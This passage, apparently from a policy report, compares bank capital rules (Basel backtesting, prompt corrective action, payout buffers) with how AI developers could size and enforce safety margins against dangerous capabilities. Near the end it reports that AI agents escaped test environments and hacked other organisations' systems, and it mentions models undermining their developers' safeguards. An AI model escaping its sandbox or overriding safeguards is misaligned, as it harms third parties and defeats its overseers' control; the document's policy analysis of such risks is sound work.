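A stress test shows how much capital a bank needs to survive a given recession, but somebody still has to decide how bad a recession to prepare for. Economists compare what capital costs with what it saves. More capital makes banking crises rarer, but it also tends to make loans a little more expensive, because shareholders want a higher return than depositors. More expensive loans reduce investment. The best capital ratio is the one at which another percentage point would cost as much as it saves.

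Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis destroys half a year's output and has a 4% chance of happening in any year. One extra point of capital cuts the chance to 3%, which saves 0.5% of annual output on average. A second point cuts it to 2.7% and saves 0.15%, and a third cuts it to 2.6% and saves 0.05%. If each point costs 0.1% of output, supervisors should require two more points. But if a crisis destroys a year and a half of output, the third point is worth requiring too. Economists disagree about how much output a crisis destroys, because it is hard to tell how much of the lost growth ever comes back, so their estimates of the best capital ratio differ widely.

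For AI, the main drawback of a wider margin is delay. The benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe, but no one can say how much lower. A developer that considered only its own interests would choose too small a margin, because it would bear all of its lost revenue but only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe such as an epidemic.

Other industries compare costs and benefits without exact figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a British principle under which firms must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Critics say the principle is vague and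 discourages innovation. But it would suit AI margins fairly well, because the developer would have to show that another month of delay would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and a rough estimate is often enough to settle that.

### Enlarging the margin after misses

All these methods set a margin in advance, but bank supervisors also have a method for correcting one afterwards. Banks that trade securities may use their own models to estimate how much they could lose. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996) compares these estimates with actual results.

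Each day, the bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. The supervisor counts the days on which the real loss was larger over 250 trading days. An accurate model should have two or three of these misses. The bank must hold capital against its trading equal to the model's estimate times a multiplier, which rises with the number of misses.

| Misses in 250 days | Multiplier |
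|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 |

The scale allows for bad luck. An accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more misses, but only about 3 chances in 10,000 of ten or more. The scale is also rather lenient, because a model that misses twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of four or fewer misses, in which case the bank faces no extra capital charge. The Committee has since replaced the 1996 standard, but backtesting remains in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* (2022).

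With this method, a supervisor can demand more capital without understanding what is wrong with a model. An AI regulator could use it too. Before each release, the developer would publish upper bounds on what its model can do, for instance that outside experts will not get it to complete more than 30% of a set of laboratory-planning tasks within six months. Each bound the experts beat would count as a miss. Suppose the developer publishes 20 bounds a year and gives each a 95% chance of holding. If its estimates are accurate, it should expect one miss a year. If the misses are also independent, the chance of four or more is less than 2%, so four could bring the full Basel penalty, an increase of one-third.

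Because the margin is measured on a logarithmic scale, increasing it by a third takes it from 6x to about 11x. With tests every 4x and growth of 9x a year, this increases the time left to respond from 2.2 months to 5.5 months.

Misses would not be fully independent, since one new prompting technique could beat a dozen bounds at once. A regulator would have to treat such a cluster as weaker evidence than a dozen separate surprises. It would also have to set the bounds well below the danger point, because no one should discover how reliable an AI evaluation is through a successful attack. Bank supervisors can learn about a bank's model from a few bad trading days a year because the bank can withstand them.

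In its 2023 policy, Anthropic similarly promised that if a model turned out to have passed the danger point during training, the company would investigate and change its policy, for example by testing more often or more thoroughly. Anthropic didn't say how much more. A scale fixed in advance would take that decision away from people who may by then have a product to launch.

### Limits expressed as probabilities

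The sizing rule gives the width of a margin but not its location. To locate the danger point, someone has to say how much risk is too much. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most developers don't state the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, and usually rely on capability thresholds as a proxy.

Aviation regulators state how much risk they will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the American standard for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, which is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one for every 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. For AI, the paper gives the example of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This example illustrates the format and would be remarkably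 loose as an actual limit.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues made the most specific suggestion about margins, in March 2024. They looked at the yearly risk that regulators in other industries tolerate for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more. The limits ranged from 1 in 10,000, which British regulators once used, to 1 in 10 billion for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic. The risk that regulators regard as broadly acceptable was generally 100 times lower than the limit. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively proposed the same gap for AI, so if the upper threshold is 1 in 10,000 a year, a lower threshold of 1 in a million would trigger the first set of stronger safeguards. Both figures refer to the risk before any safeguards.

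By this standard, Anthropic's thresholds at the time looked permissive. Anthropic provisionally described the upper level as the point where AI became the primary source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that AI would add at least as much risk as existed without it. One estimate put the risk without AI of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people at over 1% a year, a hundred times the loosest limit they found elsewhere. They also objected to tying the limit to a baseline at all, because if biotechnology raised the risk without AI to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10 percentage points before the threshold applied.

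A hundredfold margin in risk isn't necessarily safer than a sixfold margin in compute, because they measure different things. If risk rises in proportion to effective compute, a hundredfold margin in risk is also a hundredfold margin in compute, which lasts about two years if effective compute grows 9x a year. But risk may rise suddenly when a model masters the one step that had stopped most attackers. If risk rises a hundredfold while compute only doubles, the same margin lasts less than four months. A developer therefore needs a model of how capability turns into harm to tell how much time the margin provides.

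Campos and colleagues propose basing tests of AI models on expert estimates of risk. For instance, experts would estimate which hacking tasks a model would have to master before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company, and those tasks would become the test. Once a developer has set the risk it will tolerate and the test score at which it must act, these determine how strong its safeguards must be.

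### How to read a test result near a limit

A developer with a numerical limit must also decide which test result to compare with it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a choice between the average result and the upper end of its confidence interval. Using the upper end makes the margin depend on the quality of the evidence. If a model fails all 10 of its attempts at a simulated attack, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is still 31%. To bring that figure below 5%, the model would have to fail 72 attempts in a row. A developer with a poor test therefore has to stay further from the limit, but it can reduce that distance by testing better.

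The choice of margin can decide real cases. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its models improved people's biological-weapons plans, with a 2x improvement set in advance as a signal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97x. The trials were small and the company gave no confidence interval, but the upper end of any reasonable interval would have been above 2x.

Raman and colleagues also recommend acting when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe". For models whose weights anyone can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert, because the developer can't withdraw such a model or rely on its safeguards.

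### The attempt to set common thresholds

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to work out minimum thresholds that every developer could share. They estimate the expected annual harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. They then subtract the harm that would happen without AI and adjust the result for how widely the developer releases the model.

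This analysis is most developed for cyberattacks. Their central estimate is that public access to Mythos Preview's abilities would cause about $68 billion of extra damage a year. They compare this with the $1 billion in California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, although the law applies that figure to a single incident. To keep annual damage below $1 billion, access controls would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Their proposed trigger is simpler and doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole 32-step attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero, which by their definition takes only one success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both passed that point in April 2026, so the trigger can no longer give anyone an early warning.

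Anterola and colleagues found no number they could defend for biological weapons, and can only describe the kind of evidence that a future threshold would need. The base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in modern times is effectively zero, so experts have to guess how likely an imaginary attacker would be to complete each step, and nobody can check the guesses against results.

For AI research, they propose a trigger when a model speeds up progress to at least five times its past trend for at least three months. They derived this from the developers' existing policies. Anthropic's threshold is double speed, which over a year gives 12 extra months of progress, the same gain as three months at five times the speed. By their calculation, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

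This trigger comes very late and includes no safety margin. If the speed-up applied to effective compute growing at 9x a year, three months at five times the pace would mean growth of almost 16x, and a 6x margin against some other danger would run out in about two months. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is backward-looking. They intend it as a minimum that all the developers could accept, and it may be useful as one.

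### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

A figure such as "1 in 10,000 a year" can be mistaken for a measurement. Koessler and colleagues favour such limits but think their main weakness is the lack of reliable risk estimates. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A firm limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the calculation lends the result a "veneer of plausibility". One remedy they suggest is to ask different experts about each step of an attack. They conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions about AI models but not determine them.

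The $68 billion cyber estimate is very uncertain. It assumes that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and it uses multipliers for access controls that Anterola and colleagues chose themselves. But if the true cost of cybercrime is at the bottom of the range, the estimate falls only to about $14 billion, which is still far above $1 billion. A rough estimate is enough to answer a question if the answer is the same across the whole range, but it can't show whether restricted access would be safe enough, because that answer changes with the assumptions.

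The uncertainty remains if a policy replaces the number with a word. When a margin must be "appropriate" or an increase in risk "significant", experts can easily disagree about whether a model has crossed the line, and the company can choose its reading after it has seen the results. A number fixed beforehand makes that harder. Raman and colleagues ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and bank supervisors have worked with such thresholds for decades. The increases in the backtesting table, for example, are rough. The Basel Committee illustrated their size with trading results that follow a bell curve, but real markets produce extreme losses more often than a bell curve predicts. The table is still useful because banks know it in advance and supervisors can see when each step applies.

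The objection is right about the probability of a catastrophe, especially a biological one, and a developer would be mistaken to treat such a figure as a measurement. It is much weaker against the terms of the sizing rule. A developer can measure how fast its models improve, choose how often to test them, and rehearse its response. It can also check its allowances for missed abilities and later improvements against what outsiders later find. The rule can prove that a margin is too small, but not that it is large enough, because it takes the danger point as given. For example, if a developer needs three months to install its next safeguards and will not pause in the meantime, a 6x buffer with tests only every 4x is inadequate at 9x growth, wherever the danger point lies.

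## Minimums and the buffers above them

The sizing rule gives the width of a margin, but a developer also needs to know what to do when a model uses up part of it. For a bank, the response depends on how far its capital has fallen. A bank whose capital has fallen into a regulatory buffer must limit its payouts but keeps control of its own affairs, which it loses if its capital falls below the minimum.

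### Prompt corrective action

The United States has the clearest example of a minimum with fixed consequences. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed federal regulators for acting too slowly against failing lenders. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a law that sorts banks into five categories by their capital and requires regulators to act more severely at each lower level. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis. The table shows two of the capital ratios and the main consequences.

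| Category | Total capital (% of risk-weighted assets) | Leverage capital (% of total assets) | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 to 10 | 4 to 5 | Limits on deposits bought through brokers and on deposit rates |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | A plan to restore capital, no dividends, limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | Limits on executives' pay, compulsory fundraising |
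| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | Closure, generally within 90 days |

A bank that fails any one ratio falls into a lower category. Regulators have some discretion over details, but the law requires the restoration plan and, in general, the closure. Federal regulators told GAO that these rules helped state regulators close failing banks, often despite heavy pressure to leave them open.

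The system seemed to work for 15 years before a serious test began in 2007. GAO reported in an earlier review that the number of undercapitalised banks fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, though a strong economy was part of the reason.

### Why prompt corrective action came too late

Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest capital categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. Only 30 of the 569 were still open at the end of the period, adequately capitalized and not on the regulators' list of problem banks. Another 25 banks failed without going through prompt corrective action. The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1% for those that hadn't. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3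 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

One cause was the use of capital as the trigger. Capital falls late, because a borrower usually stops paying well before the bank records the loss. At the end of 2007, bad loans already made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1% at healthy ones, but most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Capital then fell quickly, and nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Of the 270, 40% first entered the process in one of the two lowest categories, so regulators could not try the milder measures first.

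The regulators also knew about the trouble and were slow to use their powers. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, more than four-fifths had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for about 21 months. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no other enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier, such as one based on the quality of a bank's loans. It acknowledged that an earlier trigger would also catch some healthy banks.

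An AI regulator that copied the 1991 law would face the same difficulty with the trigger. A confirmed attack is the last possible sign of danger, and a model completing a whole simulated attack gives little more warning. Models can usually perform single steps of an attack before they can link them, so success at single steps is the nearest equivalent of a bank's bad loans. One large training run could also take a model from no concern to well past a threshold, like the 40% of bank failures that skipped the milder categories.

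### Limits on payouts

Regulatory buffers are a response to 2007–09, when many banks kept paying dividends as their losses mounted. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) includes figures for a group of large banks, among them Lloyds TSB, whose dividends came to 167% of its losses. Basel III therefore makes a bank retain more of its earnings the further it falls into its buffer.

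| CET1 ratio | Share of earnings the bank must retain |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | 0% |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | 40% |
| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | 60% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

A bank with a ratio of 6% that earns 10 billion may spend at most 4 billion on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The table applies to a bank with only the 2.5% conservation buffer. If a bank has other buffers too, the four bands widen to cover them all. For instance, a bank with a total requirement of 9% and a ratio of 7% is in the third band from the bottom and has to retain 60% of its earnings.

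The restrictions start automatically, so they don't depend on a supervisor's willingness to impose them. They also rebuild the buffer, because earnings that a bank retains become capital. The cost falls on the executives and shareholders who might have preferred to let the ratio fall. Of 13 jurisdictions that the Basel Committee surveyed, eight tighten the limits on payouts gradually and five ban all payouts as soon as a bank enters its buffers.

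### The 2020 test

In March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the economy, supervisors urged banks to use their buffers to keep lending. Some supervisors also released the countercyclical buffer. Most banks did not use their other buffers, and large listed banks on average ended the year with higher capital ratios than before the pandemic.

That doesn't prove banks were afraid to use their buffers. Governments had guaranteed loans and supported borrowers on a huge scale, so banks lost less than they had feared. A better test is whether banks that were close to their buffers lent less than banks with plenty of room.

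Berrospide, Gupta and Seay, in *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs* (2024), ran this test at the Federal Reserve with confidential loan records from 16 large American banks. They divided the banks at the median headroom, 2.14 percentage points of capital above all requirements. A bank might lend less simply because its customers wanted to borrow less, so the researchers compared firms of similar size in the same industry and county. They couldn't compare how two banks treated the same firm, because nearly all the small firms in the data had only one lender. They also looked at credit lines that expired during the pandemic under contracts signed years earlier, since the expiry date couldn't reflect a firm's need for money in 2020.

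Loan commitments to small firms grew 10 percentage points a year more slowly at banks with little headroom than at other banks, and the small firms borrowing from those banks were up to 11% more likely to lose the lending relationship. These firms were not obviously bad risks, since their returns on assets averaged about 15% before the pandemic. The banks spared their large corporate clients and cut small firms and recent customers, whom they could drop more cheaply.

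European banks behaved similarly. *Caution: do not cross* (Couaillier and colleagues, 2022), a European Central Bank study, compared the quarter of euro area banks with the least headroom to the rest. According to the Basel Committee, the banks with the least headroom reduced their supply of credit to companies by about 3.5 percentage points relative to their peers. Companies that depended on them also borrowed less in total, so other lenders didn't fill the gap.

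Duncan and colleagues (2022), however, found no significant relationship between headroom and lending across a broad set of American banks. The Committee's own analysis, with up to 152 banks in 20 jurisdictions, found that banks with more headroom lent more, but the result was no longer significant after controlling for other differences between banks. Its data are half-yearly and may have missed short-lived cuts in lending. The loan-level studies deserve more weight because they compare similar borrowers, but they are better evidence about who lost credit than about how much lending fell overall.

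### Why banks left their buffers unused

Abad and García Pascual (2022), in *Usability of Bank Capital Buffers*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, modelled the decision as a bank's chief executive would face it. Suppose the bank could run its capital down by 2.5% of risk-weighted assets in order to lend more. It would do so only if it cleared three hurdles:

- It has enough capital to stay above the level at which payout limits begin.
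- Its supervisor can expect it to rebuild the capital within a reasonable time.
- Its shareholders end up better off than if it had left the capital alone.

In a sample of 71 listed banks in 23 countries, the banks that met all three conditions made up less than 5% by market value. Shareholders were the main obstacle. For 79% of the banks, the shares would still be worth too little after three years to justify using the buffer. Investors expect a bank to rebuild the capital it uses, so they treat the missing capital as a debt, and the profit on the extra loans rarely covers it.

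These results come from a model built on analysts' forecasts rather than from observing banks make the choice. But they suggest that payout limits are only part of the explanation, because the first hurdle already excludes any bank that would trigger them. The Basel Committee likewise found no significant sign that markets react more strongly where the limits are harsher.

### A buffer that works as a higher minimum

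If a bank refuses to use its buffer, the top of the buffer is its real minimum. For example, a bank with 100 of risk-weighted assets and 10 of capital might face a total requirement of 9%, half of it buffers. If it loses 2 of capital, it could use its buffers to keep all its loans and rebuild slowly. But if it insists on staying at 9%, its remaining 8 of capital can support only 89 of risk-weighted assets, so it has to cut them by 11%, even though the buffer is there to prevent such cuts in lending.

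Berrospide and colleagues conclude that banks treated the buffers as "de facto minimum requirements". This is consistent with research cited by the Basel Committee, in which 70 euro area banks adjusted their target ratios as much for a change in buffers as for a change in the minimum. The banks even responded to a supervisor's guidance, although missing it triggers no automatic restriction.

The Committee found a similar pattern under prompt corrective action, which requires restoration plans from banks that fall below 8%. In 2005 American banks clustered just above 10%, the threshold for the top category. The Committee compared 325 banks that dipped to between 8% and 10% during the crisis with 596 that came close to 10% but stayed above it. The banks that fell below 10% lent less for years afterwards, even allowing for differences in size, profits and losses.

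Overlapping rules can also make a buffer unusable. About 10% of the 144 banks in another of the Committee's samples couldn't have used any of their buffers without breaching the separate leverage ratio. An AI developer could have the same problem, because a model well below its limit on biological weapons might already be at its limit on cyberattacks.

Banks that enter their buffers often recover. Supervisors told the Committee of 26 cases since 2017, mostly small banks that had entered involuntarily after losses. The median stay was eight and a half months. Ten banks recovered without special measures, but four were passed to the authorities that deal with failed banks.

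It is hard for supervisors to make the consequences of using a buffer severe enough that banks don't run it down in good times, but mild enough that they will use it in bad ones. Berrospide and colleagues suggest telling banks exactly how long any relief will last, because a bank that might have to rebuild its buffer next year has little reason to draw on it now.

### Which part of an AI margin a developer may use

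Banks that don't use their buffers in a recession do harm because the public needs them to lend. The public gains much less when an AI developer reduces its safety margin because a rival is about to launch. A buffer that works as a higher minimum is therefore a smaller problem in AI, and may even be what a regulator wants.

There is still a case for letting developers use a little of the margin. Test results are noisy, and if the slightest shortfall stops a launch, everyone who worked on the model has a reason to dispute the test. Graduated consequences, like those in the Basel table, make a small miss less serious.

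The sizing rule helps identify which part of the margin can serve as a buffer. One part allows for abilities that testers missed and tricks that users will discover later. The developer can't safely use that part, because the model may already be that much more capable than its test results indicate. The rest allows for growth while the developer tests and responds, and that growth stops when training stops. In the earlier example, the 7.5x margin combined 2x for missed abilities, 1.5x for later discoveries and 2.5x for growth. The first two multiply to 3x, which should be a strict minimum, so only the 2.5x for growth can serve as a buffer.

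The table below shows how the restrictions could tighten. It is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted anything like it.

| Measured distance from the danger point | Launch | Training of more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5x or more | As planned | Continues |
| 5x to 7.5x | As planned, but without new tools or wider access later | Continues, with tests twice as often |
| 3x to 5x | Vetted customers only | Stops |
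| Below 3x | None | Stops |

A developer, like a bank, should be able to enter the buffer without permission, but restrictions should then begin automatically. The 2008 financial crisis is a strong argument against leaving them to a supervisor's discretion, though a supervisor should still be able to impose stricter ones. The supervisor should also close the buffer to any developer that planned to use it. It could detect such planning by comparing the result with the forecast the developer filed before training.

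Someone other than the executive responsible for the product should also certify the distance from the minimum. The European Commission's Code of Practice describes a suitable person, a senior manager who monitors risk and has no responsibility for research or products. An outside evaluator would be even better, at least for the band closest to the minimum.

The deadline for rebuilding should follow from the allowance for later discoveries. If 1.5x covers what users are likely to find in six months, the developer has six months from launch to strengthen its safeguards until the distance is 7.5x again. If it misses the deadline, it moves down a row in the table. Rerunning the same test until the score improves wouldn't count as rebuilding.

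### A bad result a week before launch

Suppose a developer with this margin expects its new model to be 8x from the danger point. A week before launch, its testers report 4x. A rival released a similar model the previous week, and customers are waiting.

Without a rule for partial use, the executives can cancel the launch or decide that 4x is enough, and everything they can see that week favours the second choice. If they followed the table, they would launch on time to vetted customers and stop training the next model. The 3x minimum leaves only 1.33x for growth, which would last less than seven weeks if effective compute grows 9x a year, so stopping is less excessive than it may look.

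The limited launch might itself restore some of the margin. Fewer attackers can reach the model, so the danger point may rise, and if the developer could show that the distance to it had doubled to 8x, it could resume training. This works only against misuse by customers, not against theft of the weights or a model that undermines its developer's own safeguards.

If the testers had reported 2.5x, the model would be below the minimum and the developer couldn't launch it, whatever the rival had done. That decision would be painful even with the table in place. Graduated steps reduce the pressure on the test at 7.5x and 5x, but a developer whose model scores 2.9x will still push hard for the 0.1x it needs to reach the minimum.

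An AI developer would also be far more willing than a bank to use its buffer. Bank shareholders dislike seeing the buffer used, whereas investors in an AI company would probably welcome a launch made possible by using it. Limits on dividends would mean little to a fast-growing company that pays none. The halt to training would hurt, because it threatens the developer's place in the next generation of models. For the same reason, a developer under competitive stress is unlikely to observe the halt for long unless somebody outside the company can enforce it.

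Measure 4.2 of the Code is stricter than the table. A developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable with the safety margin included, so the entire margin is a minimum and none of it is a usable buffer. A developer that justified a 7.5x margin but then measured 4x would have to restrict the model or add safeguards, then reassess the risk before launching.

But the developer also decides how large a margin is appropriate, and it could decide that week that 4x is enough. The Code requires a changelog for any update to a developer's framework, but no waiting period between an update and a launch. The developer doesn't have to send the AI Office its report on the model until launch day. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report may come up to 15 business days later, but an interim report with the details of the margin is still due by launch day. The office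 could therefore learn about a thinner margin on the day the model launches. A rule that fixed the margin before testing began would prevent this.

### Who can enforce a minimum now

Only a public authority can impose a minimum that a developer can't withdraw. A developer can drop a minimum it set for itself, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

The European Commission comes closest to having that power. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion might accept a €600 million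 fine to stay ahead, but losing the European market would be harder to accept.

The Commission may soon show how it means to use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) says some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing outside the law. Measure 4.2 covers development as well as sale, but if the lawyers are right, the Commission could enforce a minimum only once a model was close to the market, and the halt to training would remain voluntary.

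Even with full powers, the Commission has no figure to enforce, so it would have to show that a particular margin was inappropriate for a particular risk. American bank regulators had exact ratios and mandatory steps but still acted late wherever the law left the timing to them.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to setting a minimum at launch, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator could block a model but would have no fixed threshold for doing so.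 The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Of the three, it comes closest to the halt in training, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

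## Margins that firms keep by choice

No authority has yet set a figure for AI safety margins, so developers largely decide their size. Banks also choose part of their margin, called the management buffer, and it is often large. De Jonghe, Dewachter and Ongena's *Bank Capital (Requirements) and Credit Supply* (2016) found that banks in Belgium in the early 2010s had an average CET1 ratio of 14.9%, when their supervisor required 11.2%.

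### Why banks hold more than they must

Managers can't fully control a bank's capital ratio, which can fall if a large borrower defaults or if the risk weights on the bank's loans rise. A bank with exactly the required capital would breach its requirement at the first unexpected loss. *The impact of capital requirements on bank lending* (Bridges, Gregory and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the 1990s the Bank of England gave each bank a minimum ratio and a target, typically 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, to prevent accidental breaches.

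Raising capital quickly is expensive for a bank. Investors know less about its loans than its managers do, so they may take a sudden sale of shares as a sign of hidden losses and offer a low price. If the bank is already weak, some of the benefit of the new money also goes to its creditors, whose loans become safer, rather than to the investors who supplied it. Retained profits are a cheaper source of capital but build up slowly, and a management buffer gives the bank time to accumulate them.

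Credit rating agencies may give a bank with thin capital a lower rating, which makes its borrowing more expensive. Shareholders want enough capital to keep payout limits from threatening their dividends, but they object to a very large buffer because the bank could have paid some of that money out to them.

### Targets and early warnings

A bank's board uses these considerations to set a target ratio and an early-warning level between the target and the requirement. The bank in the earlier example has a CET1 ratio of 12% and a requirement of 9%. Its board might estimate that a bad year would lower the ratio by 2 percentage points, and allow another 1 point for mistakes and rule changes, which gives a target of 12%. The board might then set the early warning at 10.5%.

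If the ratio falls to 10.5%, managers have to tell the board and start a plan they prepared in advance, such as cutting the dividend, slowing new lending or selling some loans. The plan has to work before the remaining 1.5 points are gone, which would give a bank losing half a point a quarter nine months.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve the same purpose for AI models. Reaching an early-warning level carries no penalty, so managers have less reason to dispute the figures than they would with a formal requirement.

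### What banks do when the requirement rises

If the supervisor raises this bank's requirement from 9% to 10%, the bank can do nothing and let its management buffer shrink from 3 points to 2, which leaves it no safer than before. Or it can restore the 3 points by raising its capital ratio to 13%. To do that, it must either add capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets or cut those assets by nearly 8%. That makes the bank safer, but its customers may find it harder to borrow.

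Bridges and colleagues studied this choice using confidential records of British banks from 1990 to 2011. Supervisors set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank and sometimes changed it. The records included 253 changes of more than 0.1 percentage points across 53 banking groups. The researchers estimated how a bank's capital and lending moved after its requirement changed, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected every bank at once.

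When the requirement rose by 1 percentage point, the average bank's capital ratio rose by about 0.4 points in the first year and 0.95 within three. The management buffer absorbed more than half of the increase at first, but banks then restored it almost completely. These estimates are rough, since even a 68% confidence interval for the three-year figure runs from 0.4 to 1.5 points.

Banks also lent less while they rebuilt. The table shows the effect of a 1-point increase on annual loan growth in the first year.

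| Type of loan | Change in growth (percentage points) | 68% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial property | −8.1 | −10.5 to −5.7 |
| Other companies | −3.9 | −6.1 to −1.5 |
| Households, secured | −0.9 | −1.7 to −0.2 |
| Households, unsecured | −0.7 | −1.4 to 0.0 |

Loan growth mostly recovered within three years, but the total stock of loans ended up about 3.5% smaller than it would have been without the change. Banks with a management buffer below 1.5% generally made sharper cuts at first, so a larger buffer gave customers some protection.

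The results for companies depend heavily on the financial crisis. Without the years from 2008 on, the effect on companies outside property is no longer significant. Supervisors may also have raised requirements at banks whose loans already worried them, and those banks might have cut lending anyway. Bridges and colleagues cite evidence against this but don't claim to rule out every such explanation.

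The Belgian study better addresses the possibility that customers wanted to borrow less. Each year the National Bank of Belgium privately told every bank its requirement for the following year. De Jonghe and colleagues combined these requirements with a register of company loans and looked at 64,183 firms that borrowed from more than one bank. When two banks treat the same firm differently in the same quarter, the firm's need for money can't explain the difference.

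They estimated the effect of a 1.5-point increase in the requirement for each of the two responses. If the bank let its buffer absorb the whole increase, its lending to a given firm grew 0.19 percentage points more slowly per quarter. If it raised its capital ratio by 1.5 points to preserve the buffer, the slowdown was 0.39 points, and the bank was also about 1.1 points less likely to take on a new borrower. Both effects are small, but about half of the slowdown occurs even when the bank doesn't try to rebuild its buffer, presumably because a thinner buffer makes its managers more cautious. The comparison leaves out the four-fifths of Belgian firms that had only one bank.

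An AI regulator would face the same uncertainty. If a new law requires safeguards that a developer already has, the developer can comply without changing anything. The public then gains some assurance that the safeguards will stay, but no additional margin. British banks rebuilt their buffers because they still had the same reasons for holding them, and developers would need similar reasons to rebuild theirs.

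Developers have some incentives to keep a safety margin. In California, a developer that stays well clear of its own thresholds is less likely to break the law by accident. Building safeguards in a hurry is also expensive. But investors, who are mostly hoping for growth, probably push developers toward smaller margins. The cases below show what developers have been willing to give up.

### Claude Opus 4

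In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that its policy reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model had the ability. The company added filters to detect requests about such weapons and tightened security against theft of the model's weights.

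It is debatable how voluntary this was, because the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards in such a case. But Anthropic had written the rule, and its executives judged the evidence. They could have accepted a weaker case for Opus 4, and nobody outside the company could have overruled them.

The filters were a modest burden for Anthropic. It had to pay for engineering work and computing power, and filters of this kind also refuse some legitimate questions from biologists, but it could still sell the model. A rival without such filters might have attracted some of those biologists, but only briefly. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI set out its own plans for stronger biological safeguards in June 2025. A firm that keeps a voluntary margin loses much less business when its main competitor adopts a similar one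 a month later.

### When OpenAI can't rule out a danger

OpenAI also treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. On 7 August 2026, it announced that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI therefore paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it worked as an agent.

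OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the company's suspicion that the model was at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. Because OpenAI acted on its suspicion, it had started to strengthen its safeguards 25 days before it had confirmation.

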